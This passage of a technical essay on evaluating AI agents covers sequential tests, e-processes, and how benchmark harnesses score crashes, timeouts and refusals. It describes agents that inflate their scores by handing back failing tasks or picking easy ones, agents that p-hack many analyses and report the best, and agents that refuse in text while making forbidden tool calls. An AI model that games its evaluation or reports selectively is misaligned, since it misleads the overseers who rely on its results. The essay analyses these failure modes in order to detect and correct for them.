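on either side of the average. After 100 measurements this is 0.33, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary 95% interval. After 10,000 it is 0.039 instead of 0.020. The company would need roughly three to four times as much data for the same precision, in return for permission to stop whenever it wants.

### Unscored failures

The gambler's bet is fair only if each episode she bets on has at most a 50% chance of success, given everything that came before. An agent that influences which episodes are scored can violate this condition without changing the stopping rule.

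Suppose the true success rate is 50%, so the null hypothesis is true, but half of the failures go unscored because the agent hands those tickets back. Out of 100 episodes, the reviewers score 50 successes and 25 failures, a success rate of 67%. The average change in the logarithm of the evidence per scored episode is

⅔ × log 1.5 + ⅓ × log 0.5 = 0.270 − 0.231 = 0.039.

Because this is positive, the evidence grows without limit, and the test rejects the true null hypothesis with probability 1. On average, rejection takes about 80 scored episodes, or a little over 100 started ones. A better test makes this error sooner, and staking a third of the money, which is ideal for a 67% success rate, reduces the average to about 55 scored episodes.

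The guarantee fails even if only a third of the failures go unscored. The success rate among scored episodes is then 60%, and the evidence tends to fall, but the chance that it passes 20 at some point is still between 44% and 49%, about ten times the limit the company thinks it has.

Changing the task mix has the same effect, even when every episode is scored. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of easy tickets and 20% of hard ones, and the queue has equal numbers of each, so its success rate on the whole queue is 50%. If it picks tickets so that 80% are easy, its success rate rises to 68%, and the evidence passes 20 after about 60 episodes.

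In each of these cases, the test correctly rejects the claim that the *scored* episodes succeed at most half the time, but the company wanted to know about all the tickets. Confidence sequences have the same limitation. For the agent whose reviewers scored 740 of its 1,000 patches, the formula above (halved, because scores of 0 and 1 vary less) gives 73% plus or minus 6.5 points. This interval is twice as wide as an ordinary confidence interval but still excludes the true rate of 60%.

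Stopping and skipping are hard to separate when episodes run in parallel. Suppose the company starts 100 episodes at once, and the agent's successes take one hour while its failures take three. Soon after the first hour, the log contains 50 successes and no failures. An agent that stops there seems only to have chosen a stopping time, but the guarantee measures time in episodes, not hours, and 50 of the episodes that started have no score. Lindon and Kallus (2026) study a related problem in *Anytime-Valid Inference Under Outcome Delay*, on online experiments where a treatment can change both an outcome's value and when it arrives, sometimes in opposite directions. They treat the timing and value of each outcome as fixed in advance, rely only on the random assignment of treatments, and estimate the total reward collected by each point in time.

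To test a claim such as "the success rate is at most 50%", the company can count every started episode without a score as a failure. A missing score can then only lower the evidence against the claim, so the 5% limit holds whichever episodes the agent drops. This requires software outside the agent to log every start, and it makes real success harder to detect. An agent with a true success rate of 75% that hands back a fifth of its tickets at random would appear to succeed 60% of the time. This method also doesn't protect against a change in the task mix.

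Lindon, who works on software experiments at Netflix, makes a stronger claim for these methods in an ERCIM News article. He observes that agents running experiments peek at results and report selectively without intending to, and calls formal statistical guarantees "the only protection available". An e-process is enough to deal with peeking. For selective reporting, he recommends procedures that limit false discoveries across all of an agent's experiments, but these require a complete record of what the agent ran.

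### Ending a run that is going badly

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies a sequential test within a single episode to decide when to abandon a run that will probably fail. A verifier, such as a second language model, scores the run after each step. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so a false positive means flagging a run that would have succeeded. The evidence is again Wald's ratio, here the probability of the scores so far among failing runs divided by their probability among successful ones. The paper proves that, on failing runs, the logarithm of this ratio grows at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process.

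The two probabilities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from past runs with a simple statistical model. An estimated ratio may not be a fair bet, in which case the threshold 1/α could produce too many false alarms. They therefore set the threshold using a second set of past runs. They record the highest value the ratio reached in each successful run, then choose a threshold that at least a fraction 1 − α of successful runs should stay below, with a margin for the small sample. With the settings in their experiments, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful past runs, and with fewer the method never raises an alarm.

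They tested it on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions, using two agents with tools and one model, Claude Sonnet 4, that reasoned step by step. A fifth of the runs served for calibration in the main results. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they compared four methods at a very lenient limit of 40% false alarms:

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
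|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score with a threshold taken from data | 12% | 36% |

The third method barely exceeded the limit but did worse on some other datasets. On the MATH problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The competing methods based on verifier scores needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

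A monitor like this cuts off some episodes itself, which could corrupt its later calibration. Suppose a company sets the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate and later resets it for the same rate using only runs that the monitor allowed to finish. The successful runs with the highest ratios are missing from the new data, so the new threshold is lower and the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75%. After nine updates it would be about 40%. The company can avoid this by letting a random sample of flagged runs finish.

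### Deciding when to release an answer

An agent that revises a patch until a checker approves it must decide when the patch is good enough. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) want to limit the probability that a system made up of a generator and a checker releases anything on an infeasible task, meaning one for which the system can't produce a reliable solution.

The earlier calculation for 20 broken patches assumed that the checker's errors were independent. Cho and Sun show that waiting for a good score is unreliable even without that assumption. If an incorrect patch has at least a 5% chance of passing on every attempt, regardless of earlier results, the probability that at least one incorrect patch passes within T attempts is at least 1 − e^(−0.05T). This lower bound is 63% after 20 attempts and 99% after 100.

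The solution compares each score with a pool of *hard negatives*, which are wrong answers to other tasks that scored well. If k of the n answers in the pool scored at least as high as the new answer, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + n). A fixed formula turns small p-values into factors above 1 and large ones into factors below 1. The system multiplies these factors and releases its answer when the product reaches 1/α.

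Cho and Sun tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, on the Python exercises in the MBPP+ benchmark. The model attempted each task ten times. The checker's score was the share of 30 visible tests that a program passed, and 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. The model solved 148 of the 178 tasks in the final evaluation at least once and never solved the other 30.

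| Release rule | Released on unsolved tasks | Released on solved tasks | Wrong answers among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun, 10% limit | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| Cho and Sun, 5% limit | 0% | 74% | 0.9% |
| First p-value of at most 20% | 6.7% | 99% | 2.7% |
| First p-value of at most 10% | 0% | 0% | none released |
| Model seems confident | 77% | 78% | 12% |
| Score is high and stable | 23% | 93% | 2.9% |

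The fourth rule never releases anything because 24 of the 170 hard negatives passed every visible test, so even a perfect score has a p-value of 14.6%, above the 10% limit. Accumulating evidence across attempts makes release possible. On an exercise about Armstrong numbers, the model had a correct program from the second attempt onwards, and repeated perfect scores raised the evidence above 10 on the seventh. Accumulation also delays release. At the 10% limit, releases on solved tasks came at attempt 6.3 on average.

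Thirty unsolved tasks are too few to confirm the limit, because they could include no false releases even if the true false-release rate were almost 10%. The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that, at every attempt on an infeasible task, a high score is no more likely than it is in the pool, whatever happened before that attempt.

One of Cho and Sun's examples seems to violate the method's assumption. On a pattern-matching exercise, the model never wrote a correct program but scored 96.7% on all ten attempts. Each attempt had a p-value of 21.6% and multiplied the evidence by about 1.185, so it ended at 5.5, below the threshold of 10. Cho and Sun present this as a success for the method, but at the same rate the system would have released a wrong program on the fourteenth attempt. After several identical scores, another is nearly certain, whereas the assumption limits its probability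 to about 21%. The ten-attempt limit prevented the release. An agent that keeps resubmitting much the same broken patch would cause the same problem.

Cho and Sun calculate how much small departures from the assumption matter. If the distribution of each p-value is off by at most ε and no factor exceeds M, the limit after T attempts rises from α to α(1 + Mε)^T. With M = 2 and ε = 2%, a 10% limit becomes 15% after ten attempts and exceeds 100% after 59, so it is little use for an agent that works for days. The limit also applies only to infeasible tasks, so it doesn't bound the share of wrong answers the system releases on tasks it could have solved.

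### When the evaluator chooses the questions

Sequential methods are more reliable when the evaluator's software picks each question and records the probability of that choice. The selection can then depend heavily on earlier results without biasing the test.

*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this to score a language model on a small part of a large benchmark. A smaller model first predicts the score on every question. The software is then more likely to select questions where the prediction seems likely to be wrong. It scores the real answer to each selected question and divides the difference between the real and predicted scores by the question's selection probability. This is close to the doubly robust estimate for unscored patches, except that the scoring probabilities are known exactly. Every remaining question has at least 40% of the chance it would have in a uniform random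 draw, so no kind of question is excluded. An e-process for each possible score turns the results into a confidence sequence.

In a simulation that stopped once the interval was narrow enough, intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time despite a nominal limit of 5%, while CELEUS intervals missed it 2.1% of the time. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, CELEUS needed a median of 3,242 scored questions out of 115,700, compared with 8,144 for a standard e-process with uniform sampling. Across three benchmarks, it needed 54–62% fewer scored questions. Zhou and colleagues note that the point estimate they report with the interval isn't guaranteed to be unbiased when the data determine the stopping point.

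*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* introduces SERPANT, which applies the idea to rankings based on human preferences. SERPANT runs an e-process for each pair of models and chooses the next comparison as in a tournament, concentrating on models that are hard to tell apart. At any moment, it limits the probability that even one of its claims about which model is better is false.

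Valid thresholds can be hard to reach with the sample sizes common in model comparisons. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao compared four ways of getting answers from Qwen2.5 models, such as giving one answer directly or sampling several, on four sets of tasks with three time limits. An answer earned credit only if it was correct and on time, so slow runs stayed in the data. The leading method varied with the task and the deadline, but the largest e-value was 3.675, far below the threshold of 20. That e-value came from comparing two methods on 120 prompts, and their outcomes differed on only three. Even betting everything on each of those three could have given at most 2³ = 8. Allowing for all 72 comparisons would raise the threshold to 1,440.

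Such a guarantee is also only as useful as the claim it covers. For example, *CITE* certifies that a particular answer is the one a model gives most often, and keeps the error rate below a chosen limit however the user decides when to stop sampling. As its abstract notes, this is different from certifying that the answer is correct.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a stopping tool with a different kind of guarantee. The tool, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), fits a Bayesian model that shares information between questions of the same kind. It stops testing when the 97% credible interval, the range that contains the success rate with 97% posterior probability, is narrower than a target such as five percentage points. It also stops if more data no longer narrow the interval.

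Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings covering three types of score and three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 questions, each repeated ten times. He ran all the trials and then checked where optstop would have stopped. It would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials. The resulting scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. Optstop would have removed fewer trials for pass/fail scores (59–84%) than for continuous ones (93–97%), because a pass or a failure carries less information.

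Stopping early barely changed the answer in these comparisons, but they don't show how often the interval contains the true rate (its coverage). The optstop tool doesn't guarantee coverage; it guarantees that the interval is narrow when the precision rule ends the test. In a separate simulation of the model for pass/fail scores, intervals with a nominal probability of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time, so a user who read them as ordinary confidence intervals would overestimate their coverage.

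Pilditch justifies early stopping in the optstop tool with the stopping rule principle, under which the reason for stopping doesn't affect a Bayesian conclusion. De Heide and Grünwald's objection to default priors applies here, since optstop's default prior is centred on a 50% success rate whatever the evaluator believes, although users can change it. For repetitions of a single question, the prior depends on the data, and Pilditch accepts that the principle doesn't strictly apply there. He argues that this prior's influence has faded by the time the tool stops.

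For a routine score on a long benchmark, a narrow interval at a fraction of the cost may be enough. Stopping once the interval is narrow is riskier when the claim is that a model almost never does something dangerous, because a few early samples without the behavior also produce a narrow interval. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a post introducing the tool, suggests trying it first on finished evaluations, then alongside evaluations that run in full, before letting it stop any early.

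Optstop also requires questions to be in random order and repeated results within each group to be interchangeable, so that their order carries no information. AISI's evaluation software can shuffle the questions but doesn't by default. Shuffling controls only the order in which episodes start. If many run in parallel and the agent takes longer to fail than to succeed, the first results will still overstate its success rate, and stopping early will preserve the error.

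## How do benchmarks and test software let the agent shape the scored set?

Test software runs an agent on each task in a benchmark, records how each episode ended and averages the scores. Some episodes produce nothing to grade because the agent refused, asked a question, ran out of time or crashed. The software can count such an episode as a failure, leave it out or run it again, and people who read the score rarely learn which it did.

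Suppose the software company tests its coding agent on 200 tasks. The agent solves 110, gives wrong answers on 50, and runs out of time on 30. The other 10 episodes crash. The success rate is 110/200, or 55%, if the company counts every task. It is 110/190, or 58%, if the company leaves out the crashes, and 110/160, or 69%, if it also leaves out the timeouts.

The company could get any of these figures by choosing a different tool. Harbor, a framework that runs agents on such tasks, counts a missing score as 0 by default, according to its manual page *Metrics*. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports, and its *Evaluation Guide* says the software flags failures that look like infrastructure problems but never removes them from the total.

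Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, still grades an episode that reaches a limit on time, messages or tokens, though nearly always as incorrect (UK AISI, *Setting Limits*). An episode that crashes gets no score (UK AISI, *Handling Errors*). By default, the first crash stops the whole run, but an evaluator can set Inspect to tolerate some or all crashes, and the average then covers only the episodes that didn't crash.

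MASEval's *Exception Handling*, a manual page for another evaluation library, recommends leaving tasks that end in an error out of the score unless the agent caused the error, and it doesn't count timeouts as caused by the agent. In its example, an agent that succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks gets a success rate of 65.22%, because only 92 of the tasks are scored.

| Tool | Timeout | Infrastructure crash | Score in the 200-task example |
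|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | 0 if there is no score | 0 | 55% |
| SWE-bench | Stays in the total | Stays in the total | 55% |
| Inspect, from UK AISI | Graded, nearly always as wrong | Left out if the run continues | 58% |
| MASEval | Left out | Left out | 69% |

### Timeouts and missing answers

Excluding timeouts from scoring helps some agents much more than others. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that the weakest agents on *Terminal-Bench*, a benchmark of command-line tasks, mostly fail by running out of time, not by giving wrong answers. Suppose a weak agent solves 20% of tasks, gets 20% wrong and times out on 60%, while a strong one solves 60%, gets 30% wrong and times out on 10%. Without the timeouts, their scores are 50% and 67%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 17.

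Scoring every timeout as zero is slightly too harsh, because an agent may have finished the task and still be checking its work when time runs out. Terminal-Bench therefore grades whatever state the agent left behind, and 11.8% of its timed-out episodes pass. At that rate, three or four of the 30 timeouts in the example would pass, and the score would be about 57%.

Whether to count tasks without a submission also affects published comparisons. *Reference Tables*, from the software consultancy nilenso, breaks down the results of two 2025 models on the 730 tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 319 (43.7%) and GPT-5 solved 265 (36.3%). But GPT-5 hit an error before submitting anything on 107 tasks, compared with 12 for Sonnet. If we count only tasks with a submission, Sonnet solved 44.4% and GPT-5 solved 42.5%, which reduces Sonnet's lead from 7.4 points to 1.9.

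Masters and colleagues found a smaller effect in two older submissions to SWE-bench Verified, both built on the same GPT-4o model. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing patches count as failures, and by 13.3 if each system is scored only on the tasks where it submitted a patch.

Either way of counting can be right, depending on which rate you want to estimate. But the rate among submitted patches is a poor guide to how well GPT-5 would have done on the other 107 tasks, which may have been harder than average.

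### Refusals and requests for help

Most of these tools count a refusal as a failure unless someone changes a setting. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an empty answer or a detected refusal a score of 0 and keeps it in the denominator. When a content filter blocks the model, Inspect lets the episode continue and grades whatever the agent produced. The *fail_on_refusal* option instead turns these blocked responses into errors, which Inspect leaves out of the average if the run tolerates errors. If 20 of the 50 wrong answers in the example were blocked responses, switching on the option would raise Inspect's score from 58% to 65%.

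Whether a refusal should count as a failure also depends on the target rate. If a safety team wants to know whether a model *could* write malware, counting refusals as failures makes a capable model look incapable. For that question, the refused tasks count as missing data.

An agent's written refusal is also weak evidence that it didn't do the task. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the public records of GAP, a benchmark that checks whether agents refuse harmful requests. Of 4,855 responses with safe text, 1,002 came with forbidden tool calls, and in 997 of those the agent had visibly refused. An evaluation that labelled these episodes "refused" without checking the tool calls would miss forbidden calls in about a fifth of the responses with safe text.

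Requests for help are harder to classify. A coding agent that ends with a question usually has no patch to submit, so on SWE-bench its patch would be empty and the episode would still count in the total. By contrast, in Liu and colleagues' training data from τ²-bench, handing over to a human was the only action that could earn more than zero, and their controller then handed over at every decision.

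Liu and colleagues blame the grader and their own decision to cut episodes short, not the controller. The same thing happened in both domains, retail (5,681 decisions) and airline (1,090 decisions).

Their main experiments, on the ToolSandbox benchmark, make this explanation more plausible. There the researchers let each copy run to its end, and the controller mostly chose between looking something up and making a change it could undo. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the ToolSandbox controller had no handover option.

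They describe two honest ways to repair the τ²-bench data but carried out neither. One is to let every copy finish, which uses the computing time that the cut-offs were meant to save. The other is to check the database and the agent's actions at the cut-off and report the result as partial credit, much as Terminal-Bench grades timed-out episodes. A later section covers what an agent learns from cut-off episodes during training.

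Scoring an episode as zero can therefore be as misleading as omitting it. A time limit that applies to every episode is part of the task, and an agent that exceeds it has failed. But in the τ²-bench data, the limit applied to every action except one, so whether an episode scored zero depended mostly on which action the researchers had forced.

### Retries

Rerunning a crashed episode, unlike dropping it, keeps its task in the denominator, but UK AISI warns that retries can also distort results. If a bug in the agent crashes it on certain inputs, the agent gets more attempts at those inputs than at the rest, and so more chances to succeed on them.

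Suppose an agent solves a task on half of its attempts, gives a wrong answer on a quarter and crashes on a quarter. With one retry after a crash, its success rate rises from 50% to 62.5%. With unlimited retries it rises to 66.7%, the same rate the company would get by leaving out the crashes. UK AISI recommends checking afterwards whether the results of retried episodes differ significantly from the others.

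That check requires a record of the retries. Inspect keeps the original errors in its log. In LangChain's *evaluate with retry*, the evaluator instead tells the software not to log runs that end in an error, then retries the examples that have no successful run. The final experiment may look complete even though some examples had two attempts and others had one.

Harbor is stricter about retries. According to Harbor's *Configs*, it makes none by default, and even when the evaluator allows them, the standard settings don't retry after agent timeouts or safety refusals. With these settings, an agent can't get a second attempt by stalling or refusing.

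Repeated runs can also hide missing scores. UK AISI describes a task with two runs, one correct and one that the grading model couldn't judge. Inspect's default average for the task is 1.0, and the summary shows no unscored tasks, although the logs for individual runs still show the missing score. If the answers the grading model can't judge are also the agent's bad ones, the agent's score will be too high.

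### Scoring by assignment

A similar problem arises in clinical trials when patients stop taking a drug. If researchers analysed only the patients who finished the course, a drug that made the sickest patients quit would look better than it is. Researchers usually prefer an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which keeps every patient in the group the trial assigned them to, whatever happened afterwards.

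The equivalent for agents is *scoring by assignment*, which keeps every started episode in the denominator and counts any episode without a verdict as a failure. This gives a score of 55% in the 200-task example. An agent can't raise its score by crashing, stalling or handing back a task, because none of those endings scores higher than a wrong answer.

*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage servers and networks, comes close to this rule. It retries attempts that fail during setup, before the agent can do anything. From then on every attempt counts, so an agent "cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". If the agent does so much damage that the checking program can't run, the attempt scores zero.

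Developers can reasonably object that a broken server isn't the agent's fault. In the Terminal-Bench data, infrastructure faults ended about 27% of all trials, and *Benchmarks as Software* filters them out before analysing how agents fail. Counting them all as failures would lower a 60% success rate on the remaining trials to 44% overall. Many papers therefore compromise, as *Group of Skills* (2026) does by counting timeouts as failures but excluding infrastructure faults.

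This compromise is safe only if the faults are unrelated to how well the agent was doing. They might be related, because longer episodes have more chances to hit a fault and agents often take longer when they are failing. If each call to the model has a 0.1% chance of ending the episode with a connection error, an episode of 50 calls has a 5% chance of a fault, and one of 500 calls has a 39% chance. In the records of MAESTRO, a collection of runs by teams of agents, Masters and colleagues found that the median failed run used about seven times as many tokens as the median successful one. Random connection errors would thus remove mostly failures, and the remaining episodes would make the agent look better than it is.

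The agent can also cause what looks like an infrastructure fault, for instance by using up the computer's memory. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, counts running out of memory as the agent's failure.

An evaluator can report the score both with and without the episodes that ended in errors, as *TerminalWorld* (2026) does, and so avoid having to decide who caused them. Between 2.5% and 5.5% of its episodes ended in errors, depending on the model. At 5.5%, a model that solves 50% of all tasks would solve 53% of those without an error, so excluding the errors changes the score little. In the 200-task example, the score ranges from 55% if all ten crashed tasks count as failures to 60% if they all count as successes.

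When the two figures are further apart, the evaluator should check whether faults depend on the agent, for example by comparing different agents on the same tasks. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists the errors of its own system, SPELL, beside those of OpenAI's Codex. On Terminal-Bench, the final tests timed out on the same five tasks for both agents in every setting, so those faults can't explain a difference between them. Other errors, such as three cases where SPELL exceeded its depth limit, occurred only with SPELL. The paper keeps all of these tasks in the denominator.

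*SkillsBench* (2026) allows a similar comparison because it tests agents with and without "skills", which are written instructions for a kind of task. Errors left 0.6% of episodes without a score when agents had no skills and 1.0% when they had them. If the 9,396 trials were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only a few percent of the time, so the skills may have caused some of the errors. The errors hardly affect the result, though. Skills raise the share of solved tasks by 16.4 percentage points with errors counted as failures, and the increase would be 16.7 points if they were left out.

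A second check is to rerun the episodes that had faults and see whether the agent succeeds less often on them than on the others. *Accelerate Bench* routinely reruns or resumes such episodes and publishes a full account of its runs. It has 768 scored runs, from eight agents with three runs on each of 32 tasks. Another 341 runs ended in failed model calls, cancellations or other infrastructure errors.

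The account also lists 65 valid runs that went unscored because the benchmark keeps only the three most recent runs for each agent and task. That rule is harmless if nobody looked at the earlier results before starting more runs. Otherwise, it would be a form of optional stopping.

Scoring by assignment also implies that rates should usually be calculated per episode, not per action. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that blocks actions that would break a rule. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, one common violation can end the episode at once, so agents without the system took only 220 actions in 20 episodes. Agents with it took 625 and had far more opportunities to break a rule. Instead of a per-action rate, the paper reports the share of episodes with a violation, which fell from 70% to 0% with the system.

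### Publishing the full record

Readers can't check any of this from a score alone. Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a *rollout card* with each result. The card contains a record of every episode, including the agent's actions, the environment's responses, timings and failures. It also includes the rule used to turn these records into a score and a "drops manifest" that lists what the rule left out. A reader could then calculate all three figures in the 200-task example.

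Their survey of 50 code repositories suggests that current practice is far from this. In 31 entries, the software drops failures without a visible count. In 11, it includes them in the score without saying so, and in the other 9 it records them somewhere, but not beside the score. The survey also found 37 cases in which two codebases would report different success rates, costs or timings for the same evidence.

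Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, a response to cheating, requires a full record of every passing trial on its 2.0 leaderboard. These records help others check that the successes are real, but checking the denominator of the success rate would also require records of failed and missing trials. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends a smaller step, storing the reason each episode ended.

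Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards don't stop a researcher from choosing a flattering measure or reporting selectively, and that privacy or licensing rules may force the publisher to remove part of a record. A developer who ran an evaluation five times could still publish a complete and accurate card for only the best run.

### Lessons that survived

Survivorship bias also affects what an agent appears to have learned. Some agents write short lessons after an episode and add them to their instructions for later ones. Zhao and colleagues studied this kind of memory on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The software tracked the agent's success rate with each lesson and, after three uses, kept the lesson only while that rate was at least 50%.

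The lessons that remained had good records, such as four wins in six uses, although the agent's overall success rate was only 22%. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is partly because the retention rule removed lessons with poor records, so they weren't counted.

The effect can be large even if the lessons are useless. A lesson that leaves the success rate at 22% has a 12% chance of winning at least two of its first three episodes. Useless lessons that survive this way average a 70% win rate at that point. The agent wrote 76 replacement lessons in 100 episodes, so it had many chances to find one that did well by luck.

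The rule also discards good lessons. A lesson that raised the success rate from 22% to 40% would still fail the test after three uses about 65% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues froze the original three lessons instead of replacing them, the agent's task score was 3.3 points above the baseline, compared with 0.08 points above it when the rule was active. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. To find out whether a surviving lesson helps, an evaluator would have to ignore the lesson's past record and compare the agent with and without it on new tasks.

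## When AI agents run the experiments, which results get reported?

An AI agent that runs experiments for a researcher also decides which of its results the researcher reads about. This creates the same selection effect as when a coding agent hands back tickets it is failing, but here the unseen cases are analyses. Suppose the software company gives an agent a year of data and asks whether a new code editor made its engineers faster. The agent can measure speed in several ways, split the engineers by team or experience, and leave out unusual weeks. Even if the editor makes no difference, an agent that tries fifty analyses and reports the best one will usually report a significant result (a p-value below 5%).

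### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often this happens. They simulated 100 datasets from an invented randomised trial of an employment scheme that had no effect on any outcome. Each dataset had 2,000 participants, half of them in the scheme, and nine outcomes such as employment, earnings and health, measured after six and twelve months. In the prompt, they asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and invited it to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants. They also told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

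A sound test would produce a significant result in about 5% of the datasets. The agents did so in 54% to 98%:

| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Significant findings it corrected for multiple tests | Corrected p-value given in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
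| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

(The last three columns cover only the reports with a significant main finding.)

The individual analyses were sound. In a related simulation, the programs Luna had written found an effect in only 4.1% to 5.9% of new datasets that had none. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Luna did the same with real data from three published economics studies, after the researchers had shuffled the treatment or added an imaginary one so that it could have no effect. It reported a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

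### Why the agents' own corrections don't help

The standard way to correct for running many tests is to raise each p-value. The Bonferroni correction multiplies it by the number of tests, and the Holm correction is slightly less strict. Three of the four agents nearly always applied such a correction, but they never returned the corrected p-value as the team's finding. A busy reader might miss the correction, since at most a quarter of the reports mentioned it in their opening lines. In 85% of Luna's reports of significant results and 31% of Sonnet's, the opening gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding.

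Even a prominent correction would not have been valid, because Bonferroni and Holm require a list of tests that is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis the agent might report. The agents instead counted the tests they ran. When Sol analysed data from a well-known study of minimum wages, it counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers reran Sol on random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and it reported 129 distinct analyses across the reruns. The list of 26 was therefore too short for the correction to guarantee a limit on false positives.

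Such corrections can also discard real effects. On 49 simulated datasets where the scheme did raise employment, Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other 9. Sol kept 30 of the 49 effects, whereas a correction based only on how often it reports that analysis would have kept 39. Whether Sol kept an effect depended partly on whether it happened to correct for multiple tests in that run.

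### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a different correction that relies on rerunning an agent from the same starting point, which researchers can't do with a human analyst. The correction measures how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when that analysis gives a favourable result.

Let q be the analysis that the agent reported, and u its p-value. If there is no effect and someone fixed q in advance, the probability of a p-value of u or less is simply u. But the reader sees q only because the agent picked it, so the relevant probability is conditional on that choice. By Bayes' rule,

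P(p ≤ u | agent picks q) = P(p ≤ u) × P(agent picks q | p ≤ u) / P(agent picks q) = u × λ.

The *selection multiplier* λ is the agent's chance of picking q when q looks at least this favourable, divided by its overall chance of picking q. If the choice doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. If an agent reports p = 0.03 and λ is 2.42, the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.42, or about 0.07, which is no longer significant.

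To estimate λ, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Let the agent analyse the full dataset, report q and u, and save a program that runs q alone.
2. Draw many random subsamples, typically a tenth of the data, and run the saved program on each.
3. Sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where q has a p-value of u or less, and an unfavourable group.
4. Give subsamples from each group to fresh copies of the agent with the original prompt. Each copy commits to its own analysis, then checks whether it matches q.
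5. Calculate the share of copies that picked q in the favourable group (a₁) and in the unfavourable group (a₀). Then λ = a₁ / (u a₁ + (1 − u) a₀).

The denominator in the last step is the overall chance of picking q when there is no effect, because a favourable result then occurs with probability u.

In one application, a team working with groups that favour more open immigration gave Luna survey data from 46 countries and asked for the "most compelling finding". Luna reported that support for government help for the unemployed was 4.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, where the immigrant share was ten percentage points higher (p = 0.0123). According to its log, it had tried six outcomes and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate", although it had described the comparison as a "breadth check". Copies of Luna picked the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32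 of 500 unfavourable ones. That gives a λ of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the finding is still significant.

The researchers also told Luna to follow known rules for choosing among 108 analyses of the survey data, which let them calculate the right answer separately. The agent reported the same analysis, with p = 0.026, under all three rules:

| Rule | Estimated λ | Corrected p-value | Exact p-value |
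|---|---|---|---|
| Report one named analysis whatever it shows | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative result | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named analysis if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative result | 14.3 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

Nobody reading only the report could tell these cases apart.

### Error rate, power and cost

With 640 replays per dataset, the corrected test found a false effect in 5 of 99 simulated trials (5.1%), compared with 98% for Luna's own p-values. On the three real studies, with 240 replays per dataset, it did so in 6 of 102 datasets (5.9%). With so few datasets, the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, no copy of the agent picked the original analysis again. In those cases, the method can't estimate λ and counts the finding as not significant, which keeps false positives down but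 isn't evidence that the correction works.

The corrected replay test also misses real effects. When the scheme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected the effect 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test that used employment as the outcome from the start. When the effect was 9.6 points, the replay test detected it 88% of the time and the other test 99%. A researcher who already knows which outcome matters does better to name it in the prompt.

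Nearly all the cost of a replay comes from rerunning the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as to run it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) puts the cost of one agent's analysis at about $1.68 and the time at about 15 minutes. At that price, 240 replays would cost about $400 and 640 about $1,100. That is affordable for a published paper but not for every question someone asks an agent.

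### What the correction assumes

The method needs a test that would be valid if someone had chosen it in advance, and data made up of independent units, such as people or whole countries. The agent must also pick the same analysis reasonably often. A prompt like "find me something interesting" may produce a different analysis on nearly every run, which leaves little to measure.

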